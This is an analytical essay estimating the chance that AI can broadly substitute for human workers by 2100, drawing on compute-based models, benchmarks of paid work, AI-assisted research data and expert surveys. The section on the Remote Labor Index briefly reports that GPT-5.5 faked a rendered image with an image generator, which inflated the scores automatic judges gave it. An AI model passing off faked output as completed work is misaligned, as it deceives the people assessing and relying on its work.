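The remaining 20% or so is the chance that training would need more computation than anyone can buy this century. Up to half of it comes from the possibility that every anchor is too low, though she allows that a breakthrough could still make training feasible in some of those cases. The rest comes from the upper ends of the anchors' ranges, especially that of the evolution anchor. The model leaves out wars and lasting bans, so the 80% is conditional on AI research continuing without such interruptions. She thought the model was too optimistic about near dates, because of unforeseen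 bottlenecks, and too pessimistic about distant ones, because researchers would probably find cheaper approaches than scaling up the methods of 2020.

### The same calculation with newer figures

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative", thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. She also saw possible regulation and the enormous investment required as reasons to expect later dates. The revision changes the likely date much more than the chance of transformative AI this century, because most of the probability she moved was already on dates before 2100.

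Effective compute, which is the computation used multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, has since grown faster than the model predicted. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, relies on John Crox's comparison of older forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and the plans of AI companies. The older forecasts had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year. In the newer data it grows 10.7-fold a year, because computation grows 3.6-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient.

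Most of the error was in Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress, which works out at roughly a 1.3-fold gain a year. Her main source was the OpenAI image-recognition result that Davidson also used, which implies that the computing power required halves every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain a year. She adjusted this downwards because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for an AI that doesn't exist yet. Later research found that measured progress can vary tenfold depending on the task, and that the old image benchmark was an easy one with little left to gain.

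These three rates give quite different answers for the medium-horizon anchor. In the table, computation starts at about 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 and grows 3.6-fold a year, and only the rate of algorithmic progress varies. The third column converts the 2026 computation into the amount needed to get the same results with 2020 methods.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Basis | Effective compute in 2026 (FLOP) | Year it reaches 3 × 10^34 |
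|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | The 2020 model | 10^27 | 2037 |
| 1.7-fold | Image-recognition result | 5 × 10^27 | 2035 |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI's data | 1.6 × 10^29 | 2031 |

The original assumptions put this anchor's median in the mid-2040s. The new dates are earlier even in the top row, because computation has also grown faster than assumed. The estimates for 2026 differ by a factor of more than 100, which changes how to interpret the last six years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, developers have already passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 without producing broad substitution, and that anchor is probably wrong, but if they improve 1.3-fold a year, nobody has tested it properly yet.

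The fastest rate also conflicts with one of the model's limits. At threefold a year, algorithms become 729 times as efficient in six years, but the model's limit for the medium-horizon anchor is a 1,000-fold gain by 2100. Either that limit is too low or the gains are about to stop. If they stop at 1,000-fold and computation keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, the medium-horizon median comes within reach in about 2035 instead of 2031.

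None of this can raise the figure for 2100 much. Faster growth might meet the remaining requirements under the evolution anchor, but it would not change the 10% set aside, as a judgement, for requirements above every anchor. Even if computing power kept rising at today's pace, the model's probability would level off at about 90% without a breakthrough of the kind she allows for.

### Two related models

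In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed a different way to estimate the compute requirement. Epoch AI describes their "direct approach" as using neural scaling laws to set an upper bound on the compute needed to train a transformative model. Scaling laws describe how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink predictably as its training compute grows. The approach uses them to estimate how much training compute a model would need before an expert could no longer tell its writing from a person's, even over something as long as a scientific paper. This is an upper bound because a model might be able to do the expert's job before it could imitate the expert that closely. The forecast then adds projections for investment, hardware prices and algorithms, much as the anchors model does.

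The direct approach uses measurements of actual AI systems rather than biological comparisons. But it relies on scaling laws holding far beyond the range in which anyone has checked them. It also assumes that imitating an expert's text is good evidence of being able to do the expert's work, though much paid work leaves little text behind.

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model takes its compute requirement from the biological anchors but also accounts for AI speeding up its own development. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the model divides AI software and hardware research into many tasks and forecasts how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate 20%. The larger this gap, the longer it takes to get from 20% to full automation, which can be many years. Research speeds up as AI automates more tasks, so full automation arrives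 sooner. Astral Codex Ten reports that adding this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and Crox got about 2030 using the newer growth figures.

These models do not independently confirm the 80% figure. The compute-centric model uses the same anchors, so errors in the anchors would make its results wrong too. The direct approach replaces the anchors but still assumes that roughly today's methods, given enough computation, will produce AI that can broadly substitute for human workers.

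### Whether computation is the limit

There are good reasons to think computing power has been the main limit on AI progress so far. Epoch AI notes that many of the algorithms behind recent progress are decades old and only became competitive once researchers had enough computing power to run them. Scaling laws show that performance improves predictably with more computing power. A forecaster who tracked computing power would also have foreseen the AI boom since 2020, which surprised many who ignored this trend.

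But algorithms contribute a threefold gain each year and computation a 3.6-fold gain, so nearly half of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, comes from better ideas. How far this weakens the case depends on where the ideas come from. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build a model in which investment in computation also produces algorithmic progress, for instance because researchers need computers to test their ideas. If they are right, computation limits both sources of growth, rather than only one, as it would if ideas depended more on talented people.

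Data could be a tighter limit than computing power. Cotra gives her 90% assuming that developers have the data and training environments they need. The medium-horizon anchor requires 10^14 data points of eight hours each, or nearly 100 billion years of experience. Nobody has such a record of people at work, so developers would have to simulate the experience or rely on skills learned on short tasks carrying over to long ones.

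There is some sign that they do carry over. Models that developers trained largely to predict the next word now complete tasks that take people hours, as we would expect if short horizons were enough. Astral Codex Ten argues that the short-horizon anchor has already failed, because today's systems can do tasks that take people seconds and we still don't have AGI. This seems to confuse the length of the tasks a model can do with the length of the data points it needs in training. That anchor requires 10^31 to 10^32 FLOP, and even the fastest estimate for 2026 is well short of it.

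### Whether the anchors mean anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the whole approach in 2021. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, just as no budget could have bought an aeroplane in 1900 but an ordinary one could in 1920. The essay *Bio Anchors* also paraphrases his complaint that forecasts of this type always put AGI about 30 years away. In the same imagined argument, Open Philanthropy replies that its method would have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years too. If so, the date has not been receding, which is a fair answer to that complaint but doesn't show that the anchors are the right ones.

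Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy objected in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique concerns assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make. His more useful defence, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, is that training one enormous model by brute force is an unusually expensive way to build AI. If it would work, the date when someone can afford it is a rough upper limit on when AI is built, because a cleverer method would only bring the date forward.

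To estimate a probability by 2100, we need only a rough upper limit on the date. Yudkowsky's argument therefore weakens the 80% estimate much less than the median of 2050, because he expected AI sooner than the report did, through either existing methods or new ones. The new kind of AI he had in mind has not appeared, but the growth of existing methods has still moved the forecasts earlier.

A more serious doubt is that adding computation might not work at any affordable scale. A bigger network could get steadily better at prediction and still never learn to run a factory. Brains are evidence that general intelligence is physically possible, but not that our training methods could find it with a similar amount of computation. Cotra gives about an 80% chance that the computation in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough with 2020 methods. She can see how someone might put the chance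 closer to one third, but finds much lower figures hard to justify. At one third, the chance of AI able to broadly substitute for human workers by 2100 falls to between 30% and 60%, depending on whether the remaining probability goes to the evolution anchor or to requirements above all the anchors.

The most important input for 2100 is a judgement, and a different but reasonable judgement can halve the estimated probability. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that estimates of the computing power required span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that Cotra spent relatively little time on prices, algorithms and spending. Her estimate for algorithms then turned out to be the largest error. The forecast dates therefore have a poor record, although the error was on the cautious side.

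This is good evidence of how fast AI is advancing but weak evidence of how far it has to go, so it should adjust the prior without replacing it. For someone whose prior is between 15% and 30%, it seems enough to justify raising the estimate to about 50% or somewhat higher. Raising it to 80% would require more confidence in the anchors than anyone has yet justified.

### If growth in computing slows after 2030

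The computing power used in the largest training runs can't keep growing 3.6-fold a year for long. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every 2.5 years, that pace requires spending on the largest run to rise about 2.7-fold a year, unless developers also make their runs longer. At that rate, spending would rise from $1 billion in 2025 to 1% of US GDP, about $300 billion, by around 2031. Shortages of electricity or chips could slow growth sooner, because power stations and chip factories take years to build. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expects compute scaling to start slowing around 2029, while Whitfill and colleagues say it is unclear whether today's rates will continue through 2030.

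Slower growth in computation would probably slow progress in other ways too. Whitfill and colleagues study the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons and computation have both grown at constant rates since 2019. In their model, this implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computation would also halve that of the time horizon. They assume that AI does not improve its own software fast enough to make up for the slower growth in computation.

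To see how a slowdown would affect the estimate for 2100, suppose computation grows 3.6-fold a year until 2030, when the largest training run uses about 4 × 10^28 FLOP. Suppose also that better algorithms reduce the computation required by the full 1,000-fold but no further, which lowers the medium-horizon anchor to 3 × 10^31 FLOP.

| After 2030 | Yearly growth in computation | Medium-horizon median reached |
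|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3.6-fold | About 2035 |
| Spending grows with the economy, prices keep halving every 2.5 years | 1.36-fold | Early 2050s |
| Spending grows with the economy, prices stop falling | 1.03-fold | Not this century |

A limit on spending alone pushes the forecast date back by less than two decades. That matters a great deal to anyone planning for the 2030s but changes the probability for the century little, because falling chip prices still make the required computing power affordable by mid-century, and leave another 50 years to reach the amount required under the long-horizon anchor.

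If prices instead stop falling, the largest run in 2100 would be only about eight times as large as in 2030, at 3 × 10^29 FLOP. In the original model, projects reached that size in the mid-2030s, when its probability curve was somewhere between 8% and 47%. A rough reading gives 20% to 25%, which is close to the estimate from history alone. The blogger Nostalgebraist made a similar point when he called the model a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law (the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser chips) continues. Astral Codex Ten replies that AGI now looks likely to arrive before the trend breaks down. This may be right, but it depends on algorithmic progress continuing at its recent pace for several more years.

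Better algorithms could also make up for stagnant hardware. In the worst row of the table, the largest run falls short of the medium-horizon median by a factor of 100. Algorithmic progress would close that gap in a little over four years at recent rates, or in nearly 18 years at the original model's rate of 1.3-fold a year. In either case, the gains would have to continue past the 1,000-fold limit. A forecaster who thinks that likely can keep most of the probability even if chips stop getting cheaper in 2030.

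## Updating on what present systems can do

Developers built today's AI systems largely by adding computation, and people now use them for paid work. These systems are therefore direct evidence on whether extra computation can produce AI that does a job. How much they should change the estimated probability of broad substitution by 2100 depends on how much more likely such systems are if broad substitution happens this century than if it doesn't.

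Bayes' rule turns that comparison into a number. Let A again be arrival by 2100, and let E be the record of AI up to late 2026. Then

odds of A after E = odds of A before E × P(E | A) / P(E | not A)

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% probability means odds of 1 to 4. The fraction at the end is called the likelihood ratio.

A forecaster who starts with a 20% probability that AI capable of broad substitution is built this century can picture 1,000 ways the century could go. Someone builds it in 200 of them, and nobody does in the other 800. She might estimate that systems like today's exist by 2026 in 40% of the 200, because AI develops later or more slowly in the rest, and in 10% of the 800, with progress stalling afterwards. That makes 80 histories of each kind. Since such systems do exist, she can rule out all the other histories,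 and her probability rises to 50%. Her likelihood ratio is 40/10, or 4.

To reach 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, she needs a ratio of 16. If she keeps the 40%, systems like today's must appear in only 20 of the 800 histories without broad substitution, or 2.5%. She would have to think it very unusual for AI to get this far and then fall short of broad substitution for the rest of the century.

| Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 20% | Probability, starting from 50% |
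|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 80% |
| 8 | 67% | 89% |
| 16 | 80% | 94% |

If four results were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2, their combined ratio would be 16. But most published results come from tests of the same few models, so four good scores are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR uses their successful attempts to measure how long each task takes a person. An AI model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% horizon is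 the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about that length, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic developed in early 2026, at four hours. When METR added the same model to its chart of 50% horizons, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

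METR's longest time-horizon estimates are uncertain because it had few very long tasks and often had to estimate how long people take to do them. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

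Increasing task length by the same multiple also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons was easy to achieve, but recent models are well past that range.

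In November 2026, METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks, titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This length reportedly doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with about every four months in the earlier chart.

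Results were much worse on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The report suggests this is because developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is therefore harder to apply when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded.

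Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR advises against reading it that way. The times it gives for people to complete tasks are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project, and most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. AI systems did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

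### Tests on paid work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closer to the test an employer would apply. It contains 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, which together represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety. The AI receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the AI's work at least as good.

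The best AI system scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By summer 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%. Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026) gives the top score as 16.1%, but that figure covers only the 218 projects that Fable 5 attempted before US export controls interrupted the test (新智元, *AI打工大排行*, 2026). Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the others.

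Better test conditions probably account for some of the rise. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, access to more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until it approved one or the run reached its spending limit. That limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. Both limits are below the median project's price of $200, so quality seems a bigger obstacle than cost.

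The researchers also tried an AI judge. It agreed with human judges on the older models used to calibrate it, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% when human judges gave 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of rendering its own crude 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. Automatic scoring may therefore exaggerate the abilities of the newest systems most.

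Time horizons are not a useful measure of how well AI does on RLI projects, because AI does no worse on projects that took people longer. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. We therefore can't infer from a week-long time horizon in software how much of an architect's weekly work AI could do.

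OpenAI's GDPval also tests professional work outside coding, and the company's internal follow-up, GDPval v2, draws on projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on GDPval v2. Without the total score, this gain doesn't show how much of the work the model still gets wrong. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI could do the whole job. Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) reviews GDPval, RLI and a third test, and concludes that their tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could automate a profession from end to end.

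Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general AI capability.

Still, progress extends beyond a few specialities. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. Ability mostly rose gradually across many tasks at once, as we would expect on the way to broad substitution, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. But they chose tasks that a language model could attempt, so the result doesn't cover the parts of a job that involve no text.

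### AI that does AI research

If AI takes over much of AI research, it could help fix its own remaining weaknesses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

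These figures don't come from a fixed test, and OpenAI warns that staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). According to the same report, the main ideas behind OpenAI's newest models still came mostly from people. One researcher thought he was better than AI at recognising which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

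Naam uses these data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's measurements to current models gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

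The most detailed outside check is at Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger thezvi quotes METR's judgement that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration, mainly by assisting researchers, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

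Outsiders can't settle this because they can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed it. Thezvi infers that the private case is stronger than the public one. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so it would be unwise to update much on it.

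Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. Either the staff overestimate their gains, or other steps in the research, such as waiting for experiments, limit the effect of those gains. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's increases in measured research activity don't show that its science is going faster. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

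### How widely people use AI

Generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But many users only want help with part of their work, and keep their jobs. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that demand for freelancers has shifted and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. That fits a period in which AI does part of a project and people do the rest, and AI may also create new work for people.

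How widely people use AI today is weak evidence about the arrival of AI that can broadly substitute for workers, because people may widely use a helpful tool that never replaces them, and a capable system may go unused for years. Better evidence would be how often an employer gives AI a whole job and doesn't later hire a person to do it.

### Physical work

All these tests cover work at a computer. Even the RLI projects that sound physical, such as designing a ring, end in a digital file. The tests therefore provide almost no direct evidence about whether AI will be able to work as an electrician or a nurse, and broad substitution includes those jobs.

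Outside demonstrations, robots mostly do narrow work in predictable places. They weld car bodies and move goods around warehouses, and driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities. Robots are far from being able to rewire an unfamiliar old house for what an electrician charges. They are also harder to train than language models, which can learn from a huge stock of existing text. A robot has to practise in real time, at the risk of breaking things, or in a simulation that never quite matches the real world.

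Whether robots can do physical work by 2100 depends less on how long they lag behind AI at desk work than on when that lag begins. If AI can do nearly all desk work by 2045, robots could follow 50 years later and still arrive this century, but they would have only 20 years if desk work takes until 2080. If AI has a 70% chance of doing nearly all desk work by 2100, and robots then have an 85% chance of following in time, the chance of both is about 60%. AI engineers could speed up the design of robots, but people or machines would still have to build and test them. The lag matters less if AI only has to do "most" tasks, because it might then qualify with limited help from robots.

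### Two readings of the record

The optimistic reading is that few obstacles remain. Time horizons keep doubling, and AI already speeds up the research that produces better AI. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computation, data or new algorithms would block progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the investigation and it may have missed something. Thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts AI that can fully take over its own development less than a year away.

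Sceptics reply that a job is more than a collection of tasks. If a piece of work has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct errors will finish it properly only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%. OpenAI says that in one test on spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra gave the right answer in all five attempts on 62.5% of the questions, which is impressive but may be too unreliable for accounting. Employees also know their firm's customers and past mistakes, and get better at the job over months. Tests that give AI one self-contained project at a time can't show whether it would do the same.

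The sceptics seem right about today's systems, but their objection lowers the estimate for 2100 only if the weaknesses last, and there are 74 years left to fix them. If Naam's 16 minutes is the true 80% horizon, a working year of 2,000 hours is about 13 doublings away. Even if the horizon doubled only every two years, far more slowly than METR's trend, it would reach a full working year in the early 2050s. Someone can therefore accept Naam's case against imminent superintelligence and still think broad substitution will probably come this century.

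The most plausible cause of a lasting plateau in this record is that AI learns well only when someone can easily check its answers. It may take years to judge whether someone chose a good research direction or managed a team well. METR also couldn't get a single useful test design out of the models, which fits this explanation. The RLI results count against it, though not conclusively. The best score on projects such as animations and floor plans rose more than sixfold in nine months, even though a program can't reliably tell whether a client would accept the work.

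### How far to move

A likelihood ratio between 3 and 8 seems defensible for the whole record, which would raise a 20% prior to between 43% and 67%. Systems that do week-long software tasks and some complete freelance projects would be surprising in a century in which AI never gets close to replacing most workers. But a ratio of 16 would be too high, because AI could become an excellent assistant and then improve only slowly. The weak results on judgement and the narrow range of work that robots do are also reasons for a lower ratio.

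The computing trends have already raised the estimate to about 50%, so it would be wrong to apply the full ratio on top of that. Growth in computation and better algorithms produced most of these advances, and someone who trusted the trends already expected much of what has happened. But there was serious doubt about the computing estimate because extra computation might not have turned into useful work. It did, and a further ratio of 1.5 to 2 seems fair for that new information, which raises the estimate to between 60% and 67%.

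Raising the estimate from there to 80% would take stronger evidence than any test has yet produced. An AI that held an ordinary office job for a year, learned from its colleagues and corrected its own mistakes might provide it, especially if it could then do the same in a very different profession. A robot that could do a plumber's rounds in unfamiliar houses would be almost as strong evidence, because present systems have demonstrated the least in physical work.

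## Reading expert surveys and forecasting panels

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask when AI will reach some standard, and rarely ask how likely it is to do so by 2100. Analysts estimate that probability by fitting a curve to the answers. In the largest series of surveys, changing only the wording of the question can move the estimate from 20% to above 95%. Forecasting panels ask about 2100 directly and get answers of 75% to 85%, but the events they ask about differ from broad substitution.

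### Four rounds of the same survey

AI Impacts has run its survey four times. It contacts every researcher it can reach who has recently published at the leading AI venues. It used two conferences in 2016 and 2022 and has used six venues since. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports on the first round. The fourth took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, so even the newest answers are nearly two years old. The table shows when the pooled forecast gives a 50% chance that machines can do every task (HLMI) and that they can do every occupation (FAOL). The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the last come from Portfolio.

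| Round | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

To get a probability for 2100, we need more of the curve than its midpoint. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 round in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and lists other points on the curves. The HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, so it is a little under 80% in 2100. The FAOL curve is a little under 50% in 2100, and just over 50% in the newest round. The 2023 FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a sizeable minority of respondents gave FAOL very little chance even over several centuries and pulled the average down.

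### One survey, four answers

The 2023 dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) were 69 years apart, though they should nearly coincide, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. In *AI Impacts Survey*, TheZvi asks whether respondents expect people to have AI that is better at everything, including AI research, and then leave it unused for generations. Both questions are only about feasibility, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, but some respondents may have taken adoption into account anyway.

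The order of the questions seems a more likely cause. Before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asks for dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asks respondents to name an occupation they expect to be among the last that machines can do. Respondents who have just thought of such an occupation will probably give a later date for all jobs. People who get the HLMI question aren't asked to think of one.

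Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it and extending that pace into the future. At that pace, the median researcher's area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL in the direct questions.

AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. It asks half of the respondents for the years in which the chance that the machines are feasible will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance by fixed dates. The second group's forecasts are consistently later. In 2023, its 50% date for HLMI was 34 years away, against 17 for the first group. The same thing happens with single occupations. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer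 was 50%. But when it asked others for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. This may be because people who are asked for a 90% year infer that the chance will get that high reasonably soon.

None of the fixed dates is anywhere near 2100. They stop 40 years ahead for HLMI and 50 years ahead for FAOL, which in 2023 meant 2063 and 2073. Adamczewski publishes the median answer to each version of each question. A smooth curve through each set of medians, extended to 2100 where necessary, gives roughly these probabilities:

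| 2023 respondents | Named a year | Named a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | Above 95% | About 75% |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | About 60% | About 20% |

These figures are rough, because the median answers to three questions may come from different people. But AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so the four groups should hold similar views, and the differences between their answers are mostly due to the wording.

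The bottom row is probably too low as an estimate for broad substitution. The FAOL question leads respondents to think about the last few occupations to be automated, and AI could do most paid work without being able to do those. The HLMI question's "every task" is at least as strict if taken literally, but respondents who gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years probably didn't look very hard for exceptions.

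Two older surveys used definitions closer to broad substitution. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*) asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Their four groups included participants at an AGI conference, who might be expected to be enthusiasts, but researchers from a list of the 100 most cited in AI gave similar dates, with 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues (2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*) asked 296 researchers when machines would collectively be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks, and the pooled forecast reached 50% in 2060. Both results are much closer to the HLMI dates than to the FAOL dates, so there is some reason to give the top row more weight.

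### From answers to a curve

To combine the replies, AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's three answers. It then averages the curves year by year. A curve with two parameters can't match every set of three answers. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve shows 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass through all three points, and the pooled forecast hardly changed.

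The choice between mean and median matters much more. When asked about full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2100, many respondents answer near 0% and many others near 100%. Suppose 48 out of 100 researchers say 95% and the other 52 say 2%. The mean is 47% and the median is 2%. If three of the 52 switch to 95%, the mean rises to 49% but the median jumps to 95%. The mean is steadier here, although almost nobody gives an answer close to it.

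Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. It combines forecasts of 0.1% and 10% into about 1%, while the ordinary mean gives about 5%. He couldn't use it here because in nearly every year many respondents' curves are almost at 0% or 100%, which pushes the combined forecast to 0% or 100%.

He chose the median, with "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean, and gave HLMI and FAOL equal weight. His combined forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The probability by 2100 is therefore a little under 80%, about the same as on the HLMI curve alone, even though FAOL now has half the weight. This is because more than half of the combined answers for 2100 are high, and the median does not depend on how low the others are. Averaging the two published curves instead gives a little over 60%. Both methods are defensible,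 but their results differ by more than 15 percentage points on the same data.

The pooled figure also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Adamczewski's combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, but the middle half of the individual forecasts for that year runs from 25% to 100%. The narrow band around the curve in the published charts is a confidence interval for the average, which shrinks as more people answer, however far apart their views are.

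Adamczewski combined the two questions partly because readers tend to cite only one. He found seven papers that quoted either result from the 2023 survey. Six gave only the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), one gave both dates, and none gave only the date for full automation of labor (FAOL). People who know the survey through citations have probably seen only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two.

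### Panels that forecast 2100 directly

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Superforecasters gave about a 75% chance of AGI by 2100, and experts about 85%. The question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, so the answers depended partly on what forecasters thought would satisfy him. Both samples were small, and the ten-point difference could easily be due to chance.

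The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, LEAP, answered its AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

These dates assume that AGI is built before 2100. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%, rather than 50%, and the chance by 2065 is about 60%. The even-odds date is then somewhere around 2057.

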